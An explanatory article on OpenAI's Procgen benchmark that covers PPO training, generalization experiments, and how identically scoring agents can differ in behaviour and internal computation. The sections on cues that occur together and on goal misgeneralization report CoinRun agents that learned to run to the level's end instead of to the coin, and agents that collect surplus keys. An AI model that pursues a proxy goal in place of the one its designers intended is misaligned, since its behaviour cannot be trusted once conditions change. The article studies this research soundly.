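# The Procgen benchmark and the many near-equivalent solutions that reinforcement learning agents find in it

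## What is the Procgen benchmark and what is it used for?

Procgen Benchmark is a suite of 16 simple video games for training and testing artificial agents. A program generates each game's levels ("Procgen" is short for "procedural generation"), so an agent can train on one set of levels and be tested on levels it has never seen. The AI company OpenAI released the suite as open-source software in December 2019 and described it in *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) as a direct measure of how quickly an agent learns skills that generalize.

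Two agents trained on the same Procgen game can get almost the same score and yet take different routes, react to different things on the screen, or fail under different changes to the game. Researchers use the suite to study these differences as well as to rank training methods. It suits both purposes because the games take little compute to run and every level can be repeated exactly.

### Reinforcement learning in one game

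In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, sometimes receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought reward. CoinRun, the oldest of the Procgen games, is an example. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a much simpler version of platform games like Sonic the Hedgehog. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Saws, chasms and pacing enemies lie between them, and all are deadly. The agent receives a fixed reward for taking the coin (10 points in the Procgen version) and no reward for anything else. An episode, meaning one attempt at one level, ends when the agent takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

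At each step the agent receives the screen as a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses one action, such as moving right or jumping. The rule it uses to choose is called its policy. In Procgen the policy is a neural network that takes the image and outputs a probability for each action, so the same agent can play the same level differently each time. The total reward from one episode is called the return, or the score. In CoinRun the return is 10 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 if it doesn't, so an average return of 8 means that the agent reached the coin in 80 per cent of its episodes.

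Training optimizes a slightly different quantity, the discounted return, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives. A reward r at step t counts as γ^t · r, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Cobbe and colleagues chose γ = 0.999 because an optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a CoinRun level. With this γ, a 10-point coin counts for about 9.5 points at step 50 and about 6.1 at step 500. This gives the agent a mild incentive to reach the coin quickly, although the published score is the same for quick and slow runs.

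The value function gives, for any state of the game, the discounted return that the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its present policy. It is high next to the coin and low in mid-air above a chasm. Most Procgen agents learn through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which relies on an estimate of this function. PPO alternates between playing and adjusting. The agent first plays many copies of the game at once; in the standard set-up for hard levels, 256 copies run for 256 steps each. For every action in that batch the algorithm then estimates an advantage A, which is how much better things went than the value function had predicted. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for the adjustment. Let ρ be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability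 under the policy that played the batch. PPO changes the network's weights so as to raise the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two bounds. Suppose an action had probability 0.10 and turned out well. With the usual ε of 0.2, the formula gives no further credit once the probability passes 0.12, and this keeps the policy from lurching after one lucky batch. A small extra term, the entropy bonus, favours policies that keep their choices spread out. The part of the network that outputs the policy is the actor; the part that estimates values is the critic, and it learns by reducing the squared error of its predictions.

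Such an experiment uses two kinds of random number, both called "seeds". A level seed fixes one level, so the same seed always produces the same platforms and enemies. CoinRun has 2^32 level seeds. A training seed fixes the chance events of a training run, such as the network's starting weights. The distinction affects how to read error bars. In their main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues drew a new set of training levels for each of five repeats, so the spread between repeats reflects chance differences in both the levels and the training. When they compared network designs on 500 levels, they used the same levels throughout, so the spread between repeats of one design comes from training alone.

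### The sixteen games and their rules of use

One game could hardly represent all the difficulties an agent might meet, so *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) added fifteen more. All sixteen games give the agent 64-by-64 colour images and accept the same 15 actions, so one training program runs on any of them unchanged. Only 4 to 11 of these actions have distinct effects, depending on the game, according to *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026).

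The generator sets a level's layout, its backgrounds and figures, and where and when enemies appear. Transitions within the level are deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result. Even the enemies in Chaser, which seem to move at random, follow a pattern fixed by the level seed. Two agents can therefore get different results on the same level only if they take different actions.

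| Game | Task | Score after training without sight (easy) | Top score (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Run and jump to the coin at the far right | 5 | 10 |
| StarPilot | Side-scrolling shooter; enemies fire straight at the player | 2.5 | 64 |
| CaveFlyer | Steer a ship through caves to a friendly ship; targets on the way pay extra | 3.5 | 12 |
| Dodgeball | Hit all enemies with balls, then reach a platform; walls are deadly | 1.5 | 19 |
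| FruitBot | Pass through gaps in walls, take fruit, avoid other objects | −1.5 | 32.4 |
| Chaser | Collect all orbs in a maze with enemies, as in Ms. Pac-Man | 0.5 | 13 |
| Miner | Dig for diamonds under falling boulders, then leave by the exit | 1.5 | 13 |
| Jumper | Find a carrot in an open world with the help of a compass | 3 | 10 |
| Leaper | Cross lanes of cars, then a river on logs, as in Frogger | 3 | 10 |
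| Maze | Guide a mouse to the only piece of cheese | 5 | 10 |
| BigFish | Eat smaller fish, grow, avoid larger ones | 1 | 40 |
| Heist | Collect coloured keys, open matching locks, take the gem | 3.5 | 10 |
| Climber | Climb platforms and collect stars | 2 | 12.6 |
| Plunder | Sink enemy ships and spare friendly ones before time runs out | 4.5 | 30 |
| Ninja | Jump across narrow ledges to a mushroom | 3.5 | 10 |
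| BossFight | Dodge a large ship's attacks and fire when its shields drop | 0.5 | 13 |

Each game has an easy and a hard setting, which shifts the overall difficulty of the levels, though individual levels within each setting still vary a great deal. To measure generalization on hard, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels for 200 million steps of play, which took them about 24 hours per game on a graphics processor. On easy, they recommend 200 levels and 25 million steps, which took about three hours. They then test the agent on the full range of levels, with no further learning. To measure sample efficiency, which is how much an agent learns from a given amount of play, they both train and test on the full range.

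Scores differ so much in scale from game to game that a plain average would mean little. Cobbe and colleagues therefore convert each return R into a normalized return:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is the score of a policy trained with the screen masked out, and R_max is the highest possible score or a practical estimate of it. In CoinRun, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, so an average return of 8 becomes (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6. An R_min of 5 implies that an agent that sees nothing reaches the coin about half the time. A normalized score of 0 is well above random play, which averaged a return of 3.28 in Keshari's measurements.

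### How many levels an agent needs

The case for generated levels rests on two experiments, and the first grew out of the earlier work on CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They used two networks. Nature-CNN is a plain image-processing network of three layers that was common in work on Atari games, and IMPALA-CNN is a deeper one with three residual blocks (groups of layers with shortcut connections). The percentages of levels solved, averaged over five runs, include these:

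| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but failed on a third of unseen ones. This difference, called the generalization gap, closed only when they trained on thousands of levels. With 500 training levels, the two networks scored little more than one point apart on those levels but ten points apart on unseen ones. Comparing the agents only by training score would therefore have missed a real difference in what they had learned.

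The larger study repeated the design on all sixteen games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, 200 million steps of PPO and four runs per condition. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every game, and in some games the gap between training and test scores closed only at around 10,000 levels. OpenAI also gave a lower figure, 500 to 1,000 levels, for the point where agents begin to generalize at all. The standard training set of 500 levels is near that point, so agents trained on it generalize only partly and still show a visible gap in most games.

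In many games, the training score rose as the training set grew. In ordinary supervised learning it usually falls, since a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which what an agent learns on the easy levels of a varied set helps with the harder ones. They found some support for this in an extreme case. For each of eight games, they picked a single level so difficult that a random player would almost never get any reward. PPO agents trained only on that level still had an average return of 0 after 200 million steps.

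The second experiment reduced variety by giving the agent a fixed sequence of levels, always starting from level one, instead of a random level for each episode. Completing a level led to the next and failing ended the episode, roughly as in the Atari games the field had long relied on. Agents seldom got beyond the twentieth level, but in most games they became competent on the first several, and their training scores looked like steady progress. When Cobbe and colleagues then put the levels in random order, performance collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. The result does not isolate the effect of the fixed order, since agents that rarely passed level twenty had also practised on only about twenty levels, far fewer than the smallest set in the first experiment. It does show that a rising score on levels an agent has already met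 can come from either skill or memorized button sequences.

### What researchers do with it

Cobbe and colleagues first used Procgen to compare training methods and networks. They found that wider versions of the IMPALA network learned faster and generalized better, while the small Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train on the hard levels. They also compared PPO with Rainbow, which learns to estimate the values of actions and uses those estimates to choose what to do. PPO was more consistent across the suite, but Rainbow did much better in several games.

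A public competition followed at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2020. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports 545 registered participants and 4,805 submissions. Entrants submitted training code rather than trained agents, and the organizers ran it on the 16 public games and four hidden games they had built for the competition. Each agent had 8 million steps and two hours on one graphics processor. In the generalization track, agents could train on only 200 levels and were tested on 1,000 random ones.

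The winning team, TRI, reached a mean normalized return of 0.61 on generalization, against 0.20 for the organizers' PPO baseline. It used phasic policy gradient, a descendant of PPO that partly separates policy learning from value learning, and randomly shifted the images during training. The runner-up, MSRL, reached 0.53 using ordinary PPO with a penalty on large weights, a bigger network and a long search for good settings. That is four fifths of the way from the baseline to the winner, which is a reason for caution about crediting a new algorithm with an improvement when the baseline has had less tuning. Rankings also differed between the two tracks, with João Schapke's entry coming second on sample efficiency and eighth on generalization. Each team's final score was the best of three trials, which biases the figures towards lucky runs.

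Procgen is still a common test in 2026, and researchers still use the original protocols with small changes. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the easy protocol, training on level seeds 0 to 199 and testing on all seeds from 200 up. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses the hard protocol, with 500 levels, to test a penalty that favours simpler networks, and reports better generalization in four games. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) evaluates its method on six games. Because papers select different games, their average scores are seldom comparable.

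Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, ran all sixteen games, with ten runs per method. They gave the critic, but not the actor, a label identifying which of the 200 training levels was being played. The critic could then learn a separate value for each level instead of averaging over levels that look alike. In the better of two versions, returns on 600 unseen levels per game rose by an average of 40.8 per cent relative to their own ordinary PPO agent, not to the published constants. The change varied widely between games. CaveFlyer's return rose from 1.08 to 2.65, while Heist's fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

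Other recent work studies what happens inside the agents. Garcin and colleagues used Procgen to measure what information the actor and the critic extract from the screen. When the two had separate networks instead of a shared one, the actor's network carried 20 per cent less information about which training level was on the screen, and the critic's carried 35 per cent more. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses tools that highlight the parts of the image behind a decision to compare five kinds of agent on CoinRun. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained 3,000 CoinRun agents, each on 20 levels for only 150,000 steps, to predict from a network's weights how well it would do on 500 unseen levels. Few other tests of generalization require little enough compute to allow training on that scale, though agents trained so briefly are very different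 from the standard ones.

Researchers also use the games to train agents to learn from people. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) trains agents on recordings of humans playing Maze and Heist. Other work tests whether agents competently pursue goals that their designers did not mean to reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes such a test with keys and chests, in which some agents collect more keys than they could use.

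### Limits

The games are designed to be easy to learn. They test whether an agent can recognize objects on a screen and press the right buttons in response, and they require little planning beyond finding a way through a maze. They also require almost no memory. Cobbe and colleagues gave some agents the last four frames and others a recurrent network, which can retain information from earlier steps, but in most games neither did much better than an agent that sees one image at a time. Six games have a variant in which memory does matter. These variants have larger worlds, and four of them show only the player's surroundings, but the standard protocols leave them out. A single image does leave out some useful information, such as which way a projectile is flying. The Procgen version of CoinRun is much harder than the 2018 version because it no longer displays the character's speed in a corner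 of the screen.

The networks are also small. The usual IMPALA-CNN has three blocks with 16, 32 and 32 channels. The largest model in the study that introduced Procgen was four times as wide and had about sixteen times as many parameters.

A third restriction is that the generators vary the layout and appearance of a game but never its rules. Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PlayTrain*, point out that any other change has to be coded by hand, which is laborious. They had a language model write JavaScript copies of all sixteen games, and a one-sentence request is typically enough to alter a copy. Fourteen of the copies run faster than the originals on a single processor core. The copies may differ from the originals in detail, however, so a score on one of them is not a Procgen score. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, applied Procgen's design to Super Mario. They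 trained PPO agents on growing sets of generated levels, tested them on 1,000 unseen ones, and again found that more training levels generally helped. Cobbe and colleagues expected many lessons from Procgen to hold in more complex settings too. The Mario result fits that expectation, but the game is very similar to CoinRun, since both are two-dimensional platform games with generated levels.

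## When do two trained agents count as different solutions?

Suppose two CoinRun agents play the same 100 levels and both average a return of 8. Each agent reached the coin in 80 levels and failed in 20, but not necessarily the same 20. If their failures don't overlap, the agents have only 60 solved levels in common. Whether they count as the same solution depends on what has to match. The criterion could be equal return, equal behaviour, equal behaviour on altered levels too, or equal internal computation, each stricter than the last.

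### Four kinds of sameness

Equal return on a stated set of levels is the weakest requirement, and the only one that readers can check from a table of Procgen scores. The two agents above meet it.

Equal behaviour means the agents visit the same states on those levels and take the same actions there. If they choose their actions at random, they must give each action the same probability in every state they can reach. Agents that behave equally also score equally, but the two agents above show that agents with equal scores can behave differently. Even agents that solve the same levels can behave differently, for instance if one runs straight to the coin and the other takes longer to get there. It makes sense to compare actions by their effects and ignore which buttons produced them. For example, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023)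 notes that the 15 actions in Maze reduce to five: the four directions and standing still.

Agents that behave the same on ordinary levels can behave differently when someone alters the game. For example, one CoinRun policy might run right until it hits the end wall, while another goes to the coin. In an ordinary level the coin lies at the far right, so the two policies can take exactly the same actions, and no amount of testing on such levels would tell them apart. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on ordinary levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, as the first policy would. Any claim that two agents behave the same on altered levels also has to specify the alterations, because the agents may agree when the coin moves and disagree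 when the walls change colour.

Requiring two agents to use the same internal computation is stricter still, since two programs can compute the same output for every input in different ways. In a maze without loops, only one path connects any two places. One program can find that path by dead-end filling, which means blocking every square that has a single exit, apart from the start and the goal, and repeating this until only the path is left. Another can spread outwards from the start, record the square from which it reached each new one, and trace the records back from the goal. Both programs give the same route in every loop-free maze. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a neural network, unrelated to Procgen, that appears to have learned dead-end filling.

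Two networks can do the same computation with different weights. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights but doesn't change what the network computes. So researchers have to compare networks by some description of the computation, such as which parts of the image affect the output most. Two networks may match under one description and differ under another, and each description needs its own numerical measure.

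### The near-optimal set

Trained agents hardly ever have exactly equal returns, so a comparison needs a margin. Let L be a set of levels and J(π, L) the expected return of a policy π, averaged over those levels. Let J*(L) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve on them. The near-optimal set for a margin ε is then

Π(ε, L) = { π : J(π, L) ≥ J*(L) − ε }

This set contains every policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. Any two members differ in expected return by at most ε, so they are near-equivalent solutions. Two policies can also be near-equivalent without belonging to the set. For example, two CoinRun agents may both average 5, which is well below 10.

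Whether an agent counts as near-optimal depends on the levels it is tested on as well as on ε. With ε set to three percentage points, the Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels are both near-optimal on those levels. On unseen levels, neither is near-optimal, and their performance is no longer close.

In most games nobody can calculate J* exactly. The practical maximum wasn't obvious for StarPilot and FruitBot, so Cobbe and colleagues used the score PPO reached after 8 billion steps with much larger batches. A common substitute is to train many models and measure each against the best of them. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) do this for classifiers in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They point out that such a pool contains only the near-optimal models that the chosen training procedure happens to reach. The procedure may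 miss many others.

### Many routes in an open grid, one in a maze

The near-optimal set can contain several solutions even at ε = 0. For example, an agent might start in the bottom left corner of an open 3 by 3 grid, move one cell at a time, and get 10 points when it reaches the top right corner. A shortest path consists of two moves right and two moves up in any order, so there are 4! / (2! · 2!) = 6 shortest paths.

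A deterministic policy assigns one move to every cell, including cells that the agent may never enter. For the policy to be optimal from every cell, each move must bring the agent closer to the goal. In the top row only a move right does this, and in the right-hand column only a move up. In the other four cells, which include the start and the centre, either move works, so there are 2⁴ = 16 optimal deterministic policies.

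There are more policies than paths because no single path passes through all four free cells. Four of the 16 policies take the agent right, right, up and up, and they differ only in cells that the agent never enters when it starts from the corner. If it starts in the centre instead, some of these policies move it right and others move it up, so a slight change to the task reveals a difference between them, though all are still optimal. If a policy only has to be optimal from the starting corner, it can choose any of the four moves in each of the four cells off its path. The number of optimal policies then rises to 6 × 4⁴ = 1,536.

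Procgen agents usually assign probabilities to actions, so the set is infinite. At each free cell, the agent can move right with any probability between 0 and 1 and otherwise move up, and it will still arrive in four moves. If the probability is 1/2 at every free cell, the agent follows each of the two paths along the edge with probability 1/4 and each of the four paths through the centre with probability 1/8.

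Discounting excludes only some slower policies. With the usual γ = 0.999, a four-move path earns 10 · 0.999⁴ ≈ 9.960 points, and a path with one extra step back and forth earns 10 · 0.999⁶ ≈ 9.940. The slower policy is in the near-optimal set if ε is 0.05 but not if ε is 0.01. It ties with the best policy on the undiscounted score that researchers publish.

Unlike the open grid, Procgen's Maze has no loops. Cobbe and colleagues generate its levels, which range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25, with Kruskal's algorithm. As O'Reilly's *Kruskal's (Randomized)* explains, the algorithm starts with each cell in its own set. It repeatedly picks two adjacent cells at random, links them if they belong to different sets, and merges those sets, until only one set remains. Cells already connected by a path are in the same set, so the algorithm never adds a link that would create a loop. A 3 by 3 grid of cells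 has 12 pairs of neighbours, but the algorithm links only eight of them, because it starts with nine sets and each link removes one. The result is a tree, a structure in which every cell is connected and there are no loops. Mini and colleagues confirm that Procgen's mazes are trees, with a unique shortest path between any two squares.

Two agents that go straight to the cheese must therefore pass through the same squares in the same order. Successful agents may still take different wrong turns, because the score doesn't penalize detours. Apart from these detours, they differ mainly in how they find the goal. One may respond to the cheese itself, and another may head for a corner where the cheese always lay in training. This makes Maze convenient for repeatedly retraining the same agent and comparing the results, since differences in route hardly interfere.

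Chaser's generator also begins with Kruskal's algorithm, but then removes walls until there are no dead ends. A finite maze with no dead ends must contain a loop, so a Chaser agent can often reach the same orb by more than one route.

### The Rashomon effect and underspecification

Statisticians met the same problem long before Procgen. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman called it the "Rashomon effect" when many different models fit the same data about equally well. He took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Breiman was troubled that such models can imply different explanations of the data. If one model of loan defaults relies mostly on income and another, with the same error, relies mostly on age, the data provide no basis for preferring either explanation.

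Later researchers formalized the effect as the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose error is within ε of the lowest. This is the near-optimal set, but defined by error instead of return. Some researchers use the name this way and others reserve it for models that behave identically, so the same two agents can count as a Rashomon pair in one paper and not in another.

Underspecification is a closely related idea that applies to the training procedure. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues introduced the term to machine learning in 2020, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They trained the same image classifier many times, changing only the random seed. The copies had almost the same accuracy on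 standard test images but differed much more on images with distortions such as pixelation.

A task can have a large Rashomon set even when the training method is not underspecified in D'Amour's sense. The 3 by 3 grid has infinitely many optimal policies whatever the training method, so its Rashomon set is large. But a method that always returned the policy that goes right first would not be underspecified, even though the reward alone doesn't favor that policy over the other optimal ones. Finding out whether training produces different policies requires running it more than once.

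### Policies that behave identically

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) defines the Rashomon effect strictly. Two policies show it if they learned from the same data and induce identical Markov chains for the task in question, but differ in some chosen measure of internal structure. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, it induces a Markov chain, which lists the states the agent can reach and the probability of moving from each one to the next. This chain contains everything about the agent's behaviour that an observer could see.

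Their measure is feature attribution, which estimates how strongly a small change in each input number would affect the network's output and ranks the inputs by the result. They compare behaviour by each policy's exact probability of success rather than by watching episodes, because in a task with chance events the same policy can succeed once and fail the next time. Their software starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and continues until it has covered all reachable states. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability.

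The only task was a small simulation in which a taxi has to pick up passengers and deliver them before its fuel runs out. Each state is described by ten whole numbers, including the taxi's position, fuel and number of completed jobs, and the taxi has six possible actions. The model checker first computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs. Gross and colleagues then trained 100 networks to copy that policy's action in every state, a method called behavioural cloning. The networks learned from the same examples and differed only in their training seed.

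The 100 networks fell into ten groups, with identical behaviour within each group. The largest group had 82 networks, all certain to complete five jobs, and the other 18 networks fell short to varying degrees. Feature rankings varied within the largest group. Gross and colleagues list nine clusters of networks with the same ranking, covering 21 of the 82. If that list is complete, the remaining 61 each had a unique ranking.

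The definition is very strict about behaviour but counts almost any internal difference, even a slight one. Two of the listed policies differ only in the order of their eighth and ninth features out of ten, and a ranking doesn't show whether the underlying scores were far apart or almost tied. All 21 policies also rank the end-of-episode feature first, though it presumably has the same value whenever the taxi still has something to do. The attribution may therefore measure a sensitivity that doesn't affect how the taxi drives.

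Gross and colleagues next took five of the identically behaving policies and raised the number of jobs. The table gives the exact probability of completing all the jobs for each policy and for two ensembles, which combine the five policies.

| | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Policy 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
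| Policy 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Policy 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Policy 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the five | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Majority vote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best choice among the five policies' actions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With seven jobs, policies that had been indistinguishable ranged from always failing to always succeeding. This is probably because the taxi reaches states where it has finished five or more jobs and still has another to do. Those states never arise in the five-job task, so the examples the networks learned to copy didn't show what to do in them.

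This is good evidence that equal behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee equal behaviour in another, but weaker evidence that the feature rankings were related to the outcome. Testing that relationship would require a comparison with policies whose behaviour and rankings both matched, to see whether they kept behaving alike as the number of jobs grew. Gross and colleagues leave the link between attributions and particular kinds of change to future work.

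In the majority vote, the taxi takes whichever action most of the five policies choose. The vote did better than a policy picked at random for six and seven jobs, but it always failed with eight, and policy 2 alone matched or beat it throughout. The last row of the table looks much better because it shows the result of a search rather than a ready-made policy. The taxi may take any action that at least one of the five policies would choose, and the model checker finds the best combination, which requires an exact model of the altered task. The worst combination of the same actions could do no better than policy 1 or policy 3, both of which had no chance of completing seven jobs. The practical benefit of restricting the actions is that the search covers 6,209 states instead of 72,064.

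None of this involved Procgen, images or reinforcement learning, and the definition doesn't carry over neatly. It requires identical training data, but a PPO agent gathers its own data as it plays, so two runs with different training seeds soon learn from different experience. Gross and colleagues suggest starting from one trained network and removing parts of it in ways that preserve its behaviour. Listing every reachable state is also impractical for a whole Procgen game, which has billions of possible levels. It is feasible for a single maze, where the mouse can stand on at most 625 squares. Mini and colleagues did something similar when they ran their network on every open square of a maze and drew the resulting action probabilities as a map of arrows.

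### Three senses of multiplicity

Apicella and colleagues divide the ambiguous term "Rashomon effect" into three. Solution-space multiplicity is the number of near-best models. Predictive multiplicity is how much those models differ in their answers to the same input, and decision-basis multiplicity is how much they rely on different features to reach the same answer. These correspond roughly to differences among agents with equal return, differences in behaviour, and differences in computation. None of the three corresponds to testing agents on altered levels, because all the tests used the same kind of data as training.

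Their experiments covered five classification datasets, with pools of 100 networks for each condition. The networks in a pool differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of their training examples, only in which neurons were randomly switched off during training (dropout), or in all three. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was about 86 per cent, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point within a pool. Yet for up to about half of the photographs, at least two of the near-best networks gave different answers. A photograph counts even if only one network differs from the rest, so a typical pair of networks disagreed on far fewer.

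The number of near-best models was a poor guide to how much they differed. On the three tabular datasets, varying only the starting weights usually produced fewer near-best networks than varying only the order of the examples, but the networks that differed only in starting weights disagreed more. They also tended to share fewer of their most important features when their answers agreed. On the two image datasets, the source of randomness mattered less. Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap between feature attributions doesn't prove that two networks work by different mechanisms, and the same caution applies to the taxi policies.

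Disagreement between classifiers is also easier to interpret than disagreement between game-playing agents, because a classifier's answer doesn't affect its next input, while an agent's action determines which state it sees next. In the open grid, two agents can disagree at the first cell, have no cells in common from then until the goal, and both score 10 points. Beside a chasm in CoinRun, one different action can change the score from 10 to 0.

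## Why does the same reward leave several solutions open?

A CoinRun agent may take several hundred actions in an episode, but it receives at most one reward, at the end. That reward can't determine every choice the agent makes. Some of the choices left open are harmless because the alternatives have the same effect in the game. Others may go unnoticed throughout training and matter only when the levels change.

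### Buttons with the same effect

All sixteen games accept the same 15 actions, so most of them have redundant actions. Keshari counted these in eight games by playing each game at random, saving 400 states, and running all 15 actions from copies of each state. Two actions counted as equivalent if they led to the same screens and rewards, and the same ending if there was one, during the action and the next four steps of doing nothing. Repeating an action from the same saved state always gave the same outcome, so chance couldn't have produced any of the differences.

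FruitBot has only four distinct actions by this test. In FruitBot and Miner, three buttons move the player left and three move it right. A Miner robot can therefore dig ten squares to the right with any of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 button sequences, all of which produce the same path and reward.

Spare buttons also distort a common measure of how settled a policy is. The entropy of a policy in a given state is

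H = −Σ p(a) · ln p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of action a. Entropy is 0 if the agent always presses the same button and ln 15 ≈ 2.71 if it presses all 15 equally often. Suppose a Miner agent always moves left but spreads its choice evenly over the three left buttons. Its entropy is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, although there is no doubt about what it will do. To remove this effect, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent buttons in each state and calculated the entropy again. Between 32 and 66 per cent of it disappeared.

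| Game | Distinct actions | Entropy over 15 buttons | Entropy after merging | Share on identical effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 4 | 2.08 | 0.70 | 66% |
| Miner | 5 | 2.08 | 0.72 | 66% |
| CoinRun | 9 | 2.26 | 0.93 | 59% |
| BossFight | 10 | 2.33 | 1.37 | 41% |
| StarPilot | 11 | 1.79 | 1.12 | 37% |
| Heist | 9 | 2.57 | 1.69 | 34% |
| BigFish | 9 | 1.97 | 1.32 | 33% |
| Dodgeball | 10 | 2.43 | 1.66 | 32% |

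CoinRun has nine distinct actions and still loses more than half its entropy, because many of its buttons are interchangeable only in some states. Merging only the buttons that matched in every sampled state lowers its entropy to 1.52 instead of 0.93. The five-step window is a weakness of the method, since two actions' effects could diverge later. These agents had also trained for only 8 million steps, but in the three games that Keshari extended to 25 million steps, the share was still between 33 and 67 per cent.

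Reward alone doesn't affect how an agent splits its probability between equivalent buttons, but PPO's entropy bonus slightly favours an even split.

### Detours that cost almost nothing

With the usual discount factor of 0.999, a detour of k steps multiplies the discounted reward by 0.999^k, however long the rest of the route is. A ten-step detour therefore loses about 1 per cent. If a direct run reaches the coin at step 100, its discounted return is 10 · 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.05, compared with 10 · 0.999¹¹⁰ ≈ 8.96 with the detour. Dying on the way loses about a hundred times as much return as the detour, so the incentive to shorten the route is much weaker than the incentive to survive. An agent can waste 51 steps and stay within 5 per cent of the best discounted return.

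The penalty for delay does become large on very long routes. A coin collected at step 950, just before the 1,000-step limit, is worth only 3.87 points after discounting, though it still counts as 10 in the published score.

A longer route can also be safer. Suppose the direct route passes a saw that kills the agent once in a hundred attempts, and a route ten steps longer avoids it. The saw reduces the direct route's average reward by 1 per cent, and discounting over the ten extra steps reduces the longer route's reward by about the same amount. The two routes then have almost exactly the same discounted return, though their average undiscounted scores are 9.9 for the direct route and 10 for the longer one.

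The penalty for a detour depends on the training method as well as the game. Cobbe and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for Rainbow, so a ten-step detour reduces the discounted value of a reward by 9.6 per cent. Some games also have their own penalties. In Plunder, every shot makes the timer skip forward, so an agent that fires carelessly has less time for the remaining ships.

### Cues that always occur together

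Running to the coin and running to the end wall look the same in an ordinary CoinRun level. To see why training can't separate them, write c for the position of the coin and e for the right-hand end, and consider two rules:

- Coin rule: go to c, wherever it is.
- End rule: go to e, wherever the coin is.

If agents following the two rules are equally good at avoiding saws and chasms, they take the same actions and collect the same reward at the same step, because c = e in every level the generator can produce. Their returns are therefore equal under any discount rate, and training on more of the generator's levels can't separate them.

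Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of evidence. Someone who sees only the training episodes, and wonders whether the game pays for the coin or for the end of the level, would update the odds like this:

P(coin | data) / P(end | data) = [P(data | coin) / P(data | end)] · [P(coin) / P(end)]

Both hypotheses predict every observed reward perfectly, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rewards don't change the odds between them. Something else, such as the network or the training method, must determine which rule an agent learns.

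A level distinguishes the rules only if the coin's position c differs from the end position e. If the coin lies on the ground along the route, an agent that follows the end rule still runs into it by accident and scores 10, so the coin also has to lie somewhere that a run to the end would miss. Langosco and colleagues' test with randomly placed coins relied on such levels.

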